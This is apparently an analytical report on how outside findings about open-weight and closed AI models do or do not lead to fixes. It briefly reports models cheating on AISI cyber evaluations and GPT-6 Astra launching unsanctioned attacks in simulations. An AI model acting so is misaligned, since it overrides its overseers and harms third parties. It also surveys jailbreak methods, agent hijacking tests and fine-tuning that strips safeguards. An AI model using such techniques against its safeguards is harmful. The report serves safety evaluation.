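Stricter filters make a model less useful to honest users. The filter that brought Fable 5 back flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one, and the requests it blocked went to the less capable Opus 4.8. The model's biology filter had been so broad that most questions about biology and chemistry also went to Opus 4.8. On 7 August, 59 days after release, an update cut these biology-related diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Because filter changes apply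 automatically, users didn't have to install the update, but they also couldn't refuse the stricter filter in July.

Developers can also ban accounts, which AISI lists among the safeguards companies use. A ban removes a person who has exploited a flaw but doesn't fix the flaw, so others can still exploit it. Bans are useful mainly when an attack needs many attempts, because the developer may notice and ban the attacker before one succeeds.

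The strongest response to a flaw is to delay a release. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which he said were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause. Anthropic found the weakness itself and held the models back before the public could encounter it.

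Even a perfect fix to a closed model protects the public only until people can get the same ability elsewhere. In late 2025 AISI, citing outside data, estimated that closed models led open ones by four to eight months. It also noted that the cost of building a model of any given ability keeps falling. AISI argues for strong safeguards because they delay wide access to dangerous abilities, which gives defenders time to prepare.

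### What a fair comparison would require

A contest between matched open and closed models would be fairer if the organisers hid the models' names, as Gray Swan did. To separate the value of the weights from differences in training, one group of testers would get the open model's weights and another would get only a chat window to the same model. Testers would also attack the open model with and without a filter.

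Nobody has tested this experimentally, and several things distort comparisons based on published records. The largest distortion is that closed developers keep many of their own findings private. Anthropic, for example, announced that its filters fell short but did not publish the tests that showed it. A count of published flaws in Anthropic's models would miss whatever those tests found, and might also miss flaws that customers reported privately.

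Testing before release makes time to discovery harder to measure. AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before launch, so those flaws have no time to discovery if it is counted from public release. It would be better to count from when the first outside tester gets access, and to record separately how many flaws reached the public.

Popularity also affects the count. Fable 5 attracted Amazon's researchers, a hacker seeking publicity and 0DIN's testers within days, while most smaller models, open or closed, attract no comparable scrutiny.

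Repairs to closed models are also hard to confirm from outside. When a reported jailbreak stops working, the developer may only have added a filter that recognises the tester's exact wording, or restricted the tester's account. To measure repairs fairly, testers would have to try new variations of the reported attack on fixed dates, such as 30 and 180 days after the report. For open models, they would test both the developer's newest version and the version people run.

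Given those limits, the dated cases provide no evidence that outsiders find jailbreaks sooner in open-weight models. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published theirs for R1 after 11 days, while Amazon's researchers found theirs for Fable 5 within three. Both dates depend heavily on who happened to look. There is less evidence to compare on flaws that users themselves would want fixed. AISI has given closed models some scrutiny of this kind. It reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Outsiders have not studied any such flaw in a closed model in as much detail as they have R1's censorship.

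### When a flaw in an open model affects a closed one

Closed models have also benefited from attacks developed on open ones. The best-known example is the 2023 study that used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to build attacks, which succeeded in about half of attempts on GPT-4 and about 2% on Claude 2. Attacks may carry over because developers train their models on similar text and use similar methods to teach them to refuse, leaving similar gaps. Vicuna's developers had also fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, which could explain why the attacks worked better on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's.

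Fixes in these cases can be slow. After the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack described in the 2023 paper, and thought its newer filters were relevant. Those filters screen for dangerous questions and answers whatever method the attacker uses, so Anthropic could add them without working out why the attack succeeded. They protect people who use the closed model but don't remove the weakness from the model itself.

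Attacks that carry over from open to closed models also make the two harder to compare. If researchers find a flaw in an open-weight model in March and show in April that it affects a closed one, the closed model's record will include a flaw that outsiders might not have found without the open weights. If the closed model's developer reads the March paper and adds a filter before April, the flaw will not appear in that record. In both cases open weights helped make a closed model safer. Developers rarely disclose where they learned of an attack they have blocked, so nobody can say how often this happens.

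## Whether later releases fixed what outsiders had found

Developers of open-weight models usually fix flaws by training the next release differently, so most of the evidence on whether outside findings led to fixes comes from later releases. These have improved on several kinds of flaw, but developers almost never say that an outside report was the reason, and some widely reported flaws remain unchanged in new models.

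### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence that a later release fixed a flaw outsiders had found is a statement from the developer that it acted on their finding. The next best is a test of the old model and its successor for the same flaw. The weakest is a better score on a broad safety test, because nobody outside the company knows why the successor improved.

Retests are most conclusive when the flaw is still there. If a published jailbreak still works on the next model, no report about it has led to an effective repair. If it no longer works, the developer may have acted on the report, found the problem itself, or made the model better at refusing in general. Developers also change a model's size and training text between releases, and either change can affect the result. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3. The new training text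 may include what people wrote about the old model's flaws, so a report could influence the next model without anyone at the company reading it.

Comparing a publicised flaw with a similar unpublicised one would help to separate these causes. Suppose the publicised flaw falls from 60% of a model's answers to 30% of its successor's, while the unpublicised one falls from 60% to 35%. Publicity could then account for only about 5 points of the 30-point drop. Researchers rarely have a suitable unpublicised flaw to compare, though, because they usually publish whatever they measure.

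### Llama 2's refusals

Meta's work on mistaken refusals is the clearest case of a developer crediting outsiders for finding a flaw it later fixed. After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, users complained that the model refused harmless requests, with one well-known example being how to kill a process (stop a running program). Researchers measured these refusals with test sets such as XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. In the model card for Llama 3, released nine months after Llama 2, Meta wrote that it had heard this feedback from developers and had changed its fine-tuning to make mistaken refusals much less likely.

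The improvement seems to have lasted. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models for safety, security and privacy. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout each scored 94 out of 100 for answering harmless requests, close to the best in the study, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 67. Its tables do not include Llama 2, so they cannot be used to measure how much Meta's models had improved.

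This only modestly supports the many-eyes argument. Nobody needed the weights to notice the refusals, and Meta had a commercial reason to act, since a model that won't answer ordinary questions loses users. Excessive refusal is also more often an annoyance than a danger, and reducing it may even have made other problems worse. Llama 3.3 scored only 48 for resisting jailbreaks, and across all the models, Deniz and colleagues found that those which answered more harmless requests tended to resist fewer attacks. The correlation was −0.39, so differences on one measure account for about 15% of the variation in the other, and most of Llama 3.3's weakness to jailbreaks must have other causes.

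### DeepSeek from R1 to V4 Pro

By the end of January 2025 outsiders had shown that common jailbreaks worked on R1, and in September CAISI reported that agents using R1-0528 were easy to hijack. DeepSeek's fullest public account of R1's safety came out the same month, in an expanded version of the R1 paper published in the journal Nature. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added details about R1's training data and safety in response to comments from the journal's reviewers. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said it would be very hard to judge whether models posed risks if developers didn't share much of this process.

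*DeepSeek-R1* rates the safety of the model by itself as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as superior with its filter running. It concedes that jailbreaks could get R1 to write plans for making explosives, that R1's reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that anyone could fine-tune the protections away. The rating for the model by itself seems fair, since *aiXamine* scored R1-0528 at 51.8 for resisting jailbreaks and GPT-4o at 51.4.

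DeepSeek also described how it had taught R1 to refuse. It trained a separate model to score answers, using 106,000 prompts with answers it had labelled safe or unsafe, and then trained R1 to produce answers that scored well. DeepSeek used scores of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training, because longer use could teach a model to exploit weaknesses in the scorer. This short safety training helps to explain why jailbreaks worked so easily.

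In listing R1's limitations, DeepSeek said it expected to solve the model's inability to use tools in the next version and aimed to stop it from mixing languages in future updates. It made no such commitment about jailbreaks in the main text. Instead, it advised developers who use open-source models to add comparable safety measures themselves, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). A critic's later post, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, still listed limited safety evaluations among the study's shortcomings. The reviewers got DeepSeek to publish more about a flaw, and the DEF CON contest got a warning added to OLMo's model card, but the model did not change in either case.

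In a retest eight months after the Nature paper, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026, *Security Stress Test*) found that a publicly shared jailbreak for V3.2 worked unchanged on V4 Pro. They concluded that any updates DeepSeek had made to the model's safeguards had failed to address it. DeepSeek released the final V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 Pro the following April, so it probably had between a few weeks and several months to respond, depending on when the jailbreak began to circulate.

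The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, ran their tests through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have blocked the jailbreak with a filter, without retraining the model. DeepSeek does filter its API for at least some content, as the "Content Exists Risk" errors in the censorship research showed. The difficulty of repairing weights therefore can't fully explain the failure.

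V4 Pro did refuse every harmful request that the FAR.AI team made without a jailbreak. This may not be much of an advance, because R1-0528 had already scored 97.4 in *aiXamine* on a group of tests that were mostly such requests. DeepSeek had apparently taught its models to recognise obvious harmful requests well before V4, but had made much less progress with disguised ones.

Hijacking is harder to follow from one DeepSeek model to the next. CAISI published an evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, but it covered only ability and cost, on nine benchmarks, and did not repeat the hijacking, jailbreak and censorship tests that had made its 2025 report on DeepSeek so damaging. Two months later, CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 included V4 as a comparison model and found V4 less resistant to hijacking than GLM-5.2. But CAISI used a new test of its own for that report, while its 2025 test used the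 public framework AgentDojo. Finding out whether V4 Pro resists hijacking better than R1-0528 would require testing both models again.

### Z.ai and agent hijacking

Developers have good reason to work on hijacking because users want it fixed. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI gathered 31 hijacking attacks from public sources and hid them in emails, calendar entries and documents to try to make the model carry out any of four malicious tasks. For each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI used practice scenarios to find the attack that worked best, then used it in the real test. None of the attacks succeeded in the real test.

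Even so, this doesn't show that Z.ai fixed anything, because CAISI's comparison did not include an earlier GLM model. Z.ai could also have trained GLM-5.2 to ignore those 31 attacks specifically, since they were public. That would be a narrow success for outside scrutiny.

In CAISI's second test, an automated system kept devising new attacks aimed at each model, and CAISI recorded how many it had to try before they began to work. GLM-5.2 took more attempts to break than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. If Z.ai had only trained the model to recognise published attacks, new ones should have worked on it about as quickly as on the other open-weight models, so at least some of its resistance is probably general. The evidence is limited, because the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. The American models also had their developers' filters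 on, which may explain part of their lead.

GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking. Public jailbreaks didn't help much, and the best of the 30 tested tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved turning a known browser vulnerability into a working attack, with up to 300 messages for each. CAISI took this to mean that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

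It's debatable whether the missing refusals are a flaw, since security professionals write attacks of this kind to test their own systems. Z.ai reported no safeguard results, so outsiders can't tell whether the company decided to allow such work or never checked.

### Qwen3.5 and the jailbreaks of 2023

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, released in February 2026, has one of the best scores for resisting jailbreaks of any model, open or closed. Deniz and colleagues gave it 99.5 out of 100, ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 at 98.5 and far ahead of Llama 3.3. They tested the models with three jailbreak methods that researchers had published in 2023: wrapping a harmful request in manipulative instructions or role play, writing it in code or cipher, and having a second AI model rewrite it until it gets through.

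Alibaba had more than two years to train against all three methods. If it did, outside researchers deserve some of the credit, although they had not been studying Qwen. Research on the first two methods focused mainly on closed models such as GPT-4, so in this case it may have helped protect an open one. Alibaba may instead have taught Qwen3.5 to refuse more reliably in general. The study's main tables give no jailbreak score for the earlier Qwen3, so they don't show how much of the resistance was new.

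A high score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist others. Within the jailbreak tests, the average gap between a model's best and worst category was 47 points, and Deniz and colleagues concluded that resisting one style of jailbreak is almost no guarantee of resisting another. R1-0528, for example, resisted about half of the attacks in *aiXamine* but hardly any when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique. The third method in *aiXamine* adapts to the model it is attacking, which makes the test harder than a list of old prompts, but the method dates from 2023. Deniz and colleagues also tested only in English, so they would have missed a weakness in Korean or Farsi.

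Other results suggest that Alibaba's safety training was uneven. Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6 on the study's general safety tests, and Alibaba's models scored lowest of any developer's in the top 20, as one would expect if Alibaba had concentrated on known jailbreaks. But the low score seems to come mostly from two tests of toxic and hateful content, which measure something different.

Resistance to jailbreaks was also much weaker in the smallest models. Every version of Qwen3.5 with at least 4 billion weights scored above 98 for jailbreak resistance, but the 2-billion version scored 63 and the 0.8-billion version 55. People who run a model on a phone or an old laptop are likely to choose one of those two. A developer can therefore fix a flaw in its main release and leave it in the smaller models released under the same name.

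### Vulnerable code across model families

The best data on successive releases is about insecure code, because two research teams have run the same public test, CWEval, on many generations of models. CWEval has 119 programming tasks covering 31 types of security weakness, and the version both teams used doesn't ask the model to write secure code. One set of checks tests whether each program works, and another attacks it to see whether it is safe. The gap is the percentage of programs that work minus the percentage that are both working and safe. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a working program 94% of the time and one that was also safe 66% of the time, a gap of 28 points.

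In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues compared four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. They gave each model ten attempts at every task and measured how often at least one succeeded. The gap shrank by 21.6 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, and by 12.9 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It shrank by only 1.9 points between Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout, a change that could easily be chance. They concluded that open-weight models had stagnated.

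*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion on seven model lines, five of them open-weight, using 380,800 generated programs. Only OpenAI's GPT line had also been in the earlier study. The table shows how much the gap changed from the first flagship model in each line to the newest, with one attempt per task. The months are those between the two models' dates in the study.

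| Developer | Weights | First and newest model | Months apart | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | Open | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | Open | M2.1, M3 | 5 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Open | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | Open | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | 11 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Open | Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −3.7 |
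| Google | Closed | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −2.7 |

All five open model lines improved by more than chance would explain. Google's line didn't on this measure, though it did when models had fifty attempts. OpenAI's gap shrank most, but over more than two years, compared with 5 to 16 months for the open lines. Santos de Moura and colleagues concluded that openness doesn't determine whether a line improves.

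Santos de Moura and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the choice of models. This is convincing because the two studies agree where they overlap. Both found that GPT's gap shrank from about 30 points or more to about 13 or 14. Cannavale and colleagues tested models from only one open-weight developer and cautioned that their findings might not apply to DeepSeek. But Santos de Moura and colleagues left out Llama because the earlier study had covered it, so the finding that Meta's models stagnated still stands.

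The gap understates how much Google improved. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working programs only 69% of the time and had a gap of about 31 points, so roughly 44% of its working programs were insecure, compared with about 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Programmers usually discard code that doesn't run, so the share of working programs that are insecure is closer to the risk they face than the gap is.

These studies are retests, so they show that the code became safer but not why. Developers could have read about the weaknesses and fixed them, or models that are better at programming may make fewer mistakes of this kind. Some of the improvement may also not be real, because CWEval is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training text.

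Two weaknesses make both explanations look incomplete. The first is log injection. If a program records what users type without removing line breaks, an attacker can add a forged entry to the log. The second, HTTP response splitting, is a similar failure to remove line breaks from the headers a web server sends. Models from almost every developer, open or closed, still made both mistakes in nearly all their working programs. Removing the line breaks takes a single step, and GPT-5 did it in more than half of its working programs for response splitting, although OpenAI's next flagship kept only part of that improvement.

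If developers had trained on CWEval's tasks, these two weaknesses should have become less common along with the others. The same should have happened if publishing a weakness were enough to get it fixed, because the benchmark had made all 31 public together. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address it shouldn't, became less common in every line. Open and closed models did differ on one weakness, the failure to check digital signatures properly. Closed models improved on it, and no open line made a comparable gain.

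New releases also brought back old mistakes. DeepSeek's V4 models wrote Python that loaded untrusted data unsafely in almost every working program where that risk arose, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Coder was clearly less secure than the other large Qwen models on six of the 16 worst weaknesses. The next Qwen release was more secure again. Several weaknesses were tested with only one or two tasks, so any single regression may reflect the task more than the model. Smaller versions can also be less secure. DeepSeek's V4 Flash wrote working code nearly as often as V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider.

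Software maintainers sometimes fixed the problem when AI developers hadn't. When models wrote code that checked a signed login token, about 73% of the working Go programs accepted tokens they should have rejected, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The usual Python library won't read a token unless the programmer names the permitted signing method, so models that used it got this right almost automatically. Outside scrutiny worked here as Raymond described, but on ordinary software.

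Neither study added politically sensitive words to its prompts, so neither can show whether V4 Pro still writes less secure code for a customer in Tibet, as CrowdStrike found R1 did.

### Censorship as the hard case

Outsiders have probably documented political censorship more thoroughly than any other flaw in open-weight models, but there is little sign that their reports led to a fix. DeepSeek released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, four months after journalists and researchers began publishing examples of censorship from R1. In December, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. CAISI had also tested the original R1 and the later V3.1, so by its ranking DeepSeek's censorship rose after months of bad publicity and then fell somewhat. CAISI's report on V4 Pro didn't cover censorship.

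For its December report, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions and measured the share of the Communist Party's talking points that the model's answers supported. The figure was about 26% in Chinese, similar to R1-0528's, but 7% in English and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested K2 Thinking only in English would have found it far less censored than a user in Taiwan would. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since its September report on DeepSeek, so the scores in the two reports can't be compared directly.

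The many-eyes argument assumes that whoever can fix a flaw will agree that it is a flaw. Software maintainers have no reason to want crashes. But Chinese regulators can shut down a chatbot service that breaks their political rules. If an outsider tells Moonshot that its model repeats the official position on Taiwan, the company learns that the model does what regulators expect. Removing the behaviour could put its business in China at risk, and more or better testers would not change that.

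Outside research could even help a developer censor more effectively. In January 2025 Rager and Bau showed how to get R1 to give the account of Tiananmen that it normally withheld. They meant this as a way to audit the model, but a company that answers to Chinese regulators could use the same paper to find a gap in its censorship. R1-0528's higher rating is consistent with DeepSeek having closed such gaps, but also with an ordinary change in its training data. CAISI also counted official talking points, which doesn't measure whether a model can be persuaded to reveal withheld facts.

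The law doesn't fully explain why DeepSeek's published weights are censored. According to Human Rights in China, it requires developers to build the Party's censorship into their models. But the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and a company can comply by filtering its own service. Alibaba seems to have done this with QwQ-32B, which was much stricter on the company's website than in its published weights. DeepSeek could likewise keep the filter on its own app and train the censorship out of the weights it publishes.

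That would take a separate round of training, and DeepSeek would need a reason to do it. It might have one if foreign customers chose other models because of the censorship. K2 Thinking's low score in English may mean that Moonshot had such customers in mind, or only that it did most of its political training in Chinese.

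## Repairing models that have already been downloaded

If DeepSeek trained the censorship out of its next model, people running their own copies of R1 would notice no difference. Each copy is a file on a computer they own or rent, and DeepSeek can't change it, delete it or find out where it is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A closed developer can add a filter on its servers and protect every user the same day, but a repair to an open-weight model helps only the people who hear about it, want it and install it.

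### What software has that models lack

Open-weight models have only parts of the system that distributes security fixes for ordinary software. On Debian Linux, for example, a package manager installs programs and records each one's version and the other packages it needs. When a maintainer fixes a vulnerability, the flaw gets an identifier in a public database, which lists the affected versions. A scanner can compare that list with what is on the machine, and the package manager fetches the corrected version, automatically if the owner allows it. Many owners were still slow to fix Heartbleed, but any of them could check whether their server had the flaw.

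| What an update system needs | Open-source packages | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| A way to identify the exact version | Version number and hash | Hash, often under a new model name |
| A record of what a product contains | Packages list the others they need | Uploaders can name the parent model |
| Public notices of flaws | Shared vulnerability databases | No widely used database of bad behaviour |
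| Automatic checks against the notices | Scanners and alerts | Scans for malicious files only |
| Delivery of the fix | Package manager | Each user downloads another model |

A developer could deliver a fix to many users just by replacing the weights on Hugging Face, whose loading software normally checks for a newer file under the same name. Developers seldom repair models this way, partly because a changed model can break products that depend on how the old one answers. DeepSeek published its May 2025 update to R1 on a separate page, as R1-0528, so programs that loaded R1 kept loading the old model.

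Hugging Face also keeps trees showing which models were made from which. In November 2025, the tree on the page for *R1 1776*, a version of R1 retrained by the AI search company Perplexity, showed 285 models fine-tuned from R1 and 25 made from R1 1776. Of those 25, 12 were quantized, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely. A researcher who found a flaw in R1 could use the tree to warn the makers of all 285 models. But the tree lists only models whose uploaders named the parent, and Hugging Face doesn't alert the makers when someone reports a flaw. Distilled models are even harder to trace, because they need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

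Derivatives usually keep their parent's flaws. A weakness to hijacking, for example, will mostly survive fine-tuning unless the new training happens to affect it. If the developer repairs the parent, the derivative's maker has to fine-tune the repaired model, test it and persuade users to switch. Fine-tuning can also introduce flaws. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the damage.

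The nearest thing to a vulnerability notice is a warning from a company that rents out the model. On its catalogue page *DeepSeek R1 0528*, Microsoft tells customers that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models" and that the model did worse on jailbreak tests. Microsoft recommends adding its content filter. Outsiders' findings did reach people who were choosing a model, but the filter works around the flaw without repairing it, and people who had downloaded R1 elsewhere had no reason to look at Microsoft's catalogue.

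### How long old models stay in use

Nobody knows how many copies of superseded models are still running. Robert Graham could count the servers vulnerable to Heartbleed because they replied to messages from the internet, but an outsider can't scan for a model running inside a company's own software.

Download counts are a rough substitute for data on which models people use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They still included models from Meta's OPT series, which was released in 2022 and replaced by Llama the following year. Microsoft still listed DeepSeek's R1-0528 in March 2026, more than nine months after its release, although DeepSeek had published several newer models. New models also spread quickly, however.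 Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text generators in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated software tests often download small, old models repeatedly without anyone needing the answers, which may explain why OPT ranks so high. But a company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers for years.

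### Perplexity's repair of R1

The July 2026 industry letter claimed that many teams can fix vulnerabilities in open models. R1's censorship is a good test of that claim because DeepSeek had little reason to remove it.

Perplexity released R1 1776 in February 2025, about four weeks after R1. Its account of the work is on the *r1-1776* download page of Ollama, a service for running models on your own machine. Experts listed about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, and Perplexity built a program to recognise questions about them in several languages. The program picked out 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let the company train on their queries. Perplexity then collected factual answers with written reasoning and fine-tuned R1 on them. It said that finding good answers was one of the hardest parts.

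When a user asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 replied that Taiwan was part of China and declined to discuss the shares, whereas R1 1776 discussed chip supplies, sanctions and nervous investors. Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 prompts, using both human and AI judges. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, the judges rated all of its answers uncensored, while R1 had censored about 85%. Scores on four tests of general ability hardly changed. The largest drop was on competition mathematics, from 80.96% to 79.8%.

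These were Perplexity's own measurements, but other groups checked them. Naseh and colleagues sent R1 1776 all 10,030 questions that R1 had censored and found no censorship in the answers. Microsoft tested the model on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and it answered 99.3% of them.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. Perplexity found that DeepSeek's V3 censored about 73% of sensitive prompts, while Naseh and colleagues put the rate at 13.4%. The two teams used different prompts, and Perplexity also counted evasive answers as censorship. If Perplexity's standard was stricter, R1 1776's perfect score is stronger evidence that the repair worked.

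The retraining seems to have replaced some of the propaganda with invented facts. Naseh and colleagues also gave 600 of their questions to the original R1, and had two AI judges pick the more factual answer from it or R1 1776. GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answer 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did so 62.5% of the time. These figures don't measure how often either model was wrong, and AI judges can make mistakes about little-known dissidents. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy.

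Rager and colleagues found a different problem in a smaller model, Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*. At full precision it resisted their automated search for forbidden subjects, but when they quantized it to 8 bits per weight, it again gave refusals that matched the Communist Party's line. Perplexity's fixed set of test questions had not exposed the problem. Quantization rounds each weight, and if the retraining had moved the weights only a little, this could have undone part of it. The problem matters because people who run large models at home usually run quantized copies. Ollama, which normally supplies such copies, had counted about 405,000 downloads of R1 1776 in its various sizes.

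Microsoft published its own repair of R1, described in *MAI-DS-R1*. It retrained the model on about 350,000 examples covering subjects with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from the public training data of the open model Tulu 3. By Microsoft's measurements, the result was as willing to answer as R1 1776, gave more relevant answers, and produced less harmful content than either R1 1776 or R1. Microsoft also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at reasoning through mathematics problems in Chinese, which Perplexity had not reported.

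Few people used Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, although it was the better repair if Microsoft's measurements were right. Hugging Face counted 284 downloads of it in the month to October 2025, compared with 57,030 for R1 1776 in the month to mid-November. No company offered MAI-DS-R1 for rent through Hugging Face, which was a serious obstacle to using a model with 671 billion weights.

The repairs to R1 are the best support in the record for the letter's claim. Perplexity, Microsoft and the China Unicom team all retrained the model to remove flaws that outsiders had reported. But each team made its own altered copy, so users had to choose between them, and the R1 that DeepSeek distributed stayed the same. If R1 had been an open-source program, its maintainers could have merged the three repairs. When R1-0528 came out in May 2025 with better reasoning, anyone who wanted it without the censorship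 needed another round of training. Few teams could pay for that, and Naseh and colleagues judged that academic researchers could not afford to retrain a model of this size.

### Whether distilled models inherit censorship

A flaw could also spread through distillation. Companies often train a cheaper model for a particular job on a stronger model's answers, and some worry that a Chinese model used this way will pass on its political slant. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that banks and other regulated firms hesitate to use models derived from Chinese ones, partly because they worry about how such a model would describe risks in China's property market.

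DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 samples from R1, and in Naseh and colleagues' tests these models had inherited almost none of R1's censorship. To test whether distillation could pass on censorship if the training data included it, the researchers added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan to 1,000 training examples and trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on the mixture. With ten stock answers added, the Qwen model gave censored answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it did so for 95.5%.

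The censorship also spread to other Chinese subjects, and the student more often skipped its written reasoning on science questions. Its scores on standard mathematics and science tests were largely unaffected, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the change.

In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds models for regulated industries, published a test in which it used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with training data that contained no censorship. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the study on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to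 100, and their scores closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 96.

A model reluctant to discuss any government's crimes would score about the same on both questions in a pair, so the pairs control for that reluctance. V4 Flash showed a gap of 45 points on the main political pairs, while each student's gap was within one point of that of the model it started from. In Albergotti's example, V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student described the evidence.

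The headline on Albergotti's article is misleading because CTGT didn't undo any censorship. Its student models started as an American model without this censorship, and the finance training didn't add it.

Both studies fit the simple explanation that a student model learns censorship from examples of it. CTGT's data contained no such examples, and several readers on Hacker News called its result obvious. Others replied that the test was still worth running, because traits can sometimes pass through unrelated data. In a 2025 study of "subliminal learning," a student model picked up its teacher's preference for owls after training only on number sequences the teacher had written. The preference transferred only when the two models came from the same family, and V4 Flash and gpt-oss do not.

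In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how strongly a teacher model's unwanted behaviour transfers to students trained only on harmless data. They used a Llama teacher and a Qwen teacher, and gave each the behaviour at different strengths. CTGT's result can't rule out such transfer between related models, and Gorlla plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese family.

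Neither CTGT nor Naseh and colleagues showed what happens when a company distils a Chinese model for general use. The company's training data would cover far more than finance and might accidentally include some of the teacher's stock answers. Thirty such answers among 1,000 examples had a large effect, but thirty among 800,000 would probably matter much less. Whether refusals appear to carry over can also depend on the test, since Rager and colleagues did find political refusals in one of DeepSeek's six distilled models. Both studies of distillation measured only political answers, so a distilled model could pass their tests and still write less secure code for a customer in Tibet.

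### Removing a flaw and removing a safeguard

Access to a model's weights lets people remove safeguards as well as flaws. In both cases they train the model further on examples of the behaviour they want, and the method is the same whether the old behaviour was propaganda or a refusal to help make a weapon. Perplexity's work on R1 was technically similar to the experiment that cut Kimi K2.5's refusals from 100% to 5%. Chinese regulators might well say that Perplexity removed a safeguard. Albergotti also accepted that if censorship is easy to strip out of a model, other restrictions are too.

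Removing a safeguard is usually easier than repairing a model. Perplexity had to teach R1 to give good answers on hundreds of subjects, and the retrained model still got some facts wrong. An attacker often only has to stop the model from refusing, because it already has the knowledge. The attacker also needs to alter only their own copy, whereas a repair protects other people only if they install it. Attackers could therefore gain more from open weights than defenders, even if many more people were working on repairs.

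The balance of benefits and risks from releasing weights is better for flaws that users want fixed, such as hijacking. An attacker's altered copy doesn't make another company's email agent easier to hijack, although the attacker can practise on the public weights.

A developer can forbid harmful uses in the licence, but this has limited effect. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of the 500 most downloaded models had permissive licences, which let people alter and redistribute the models for almost any purpose. They also noted that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect what others do with the weights.

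### Keeping track of flaws in derivatives

Chae and colleagues proposed that every open-weight model should come with a safety card, a standard form describing its origins, its safety training and how it behaved in tests. Almost all of the 500 models they studied already had a model card, but only 75% included any safety information. Much of that information was general warnings, with no description of what the developer had tested. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

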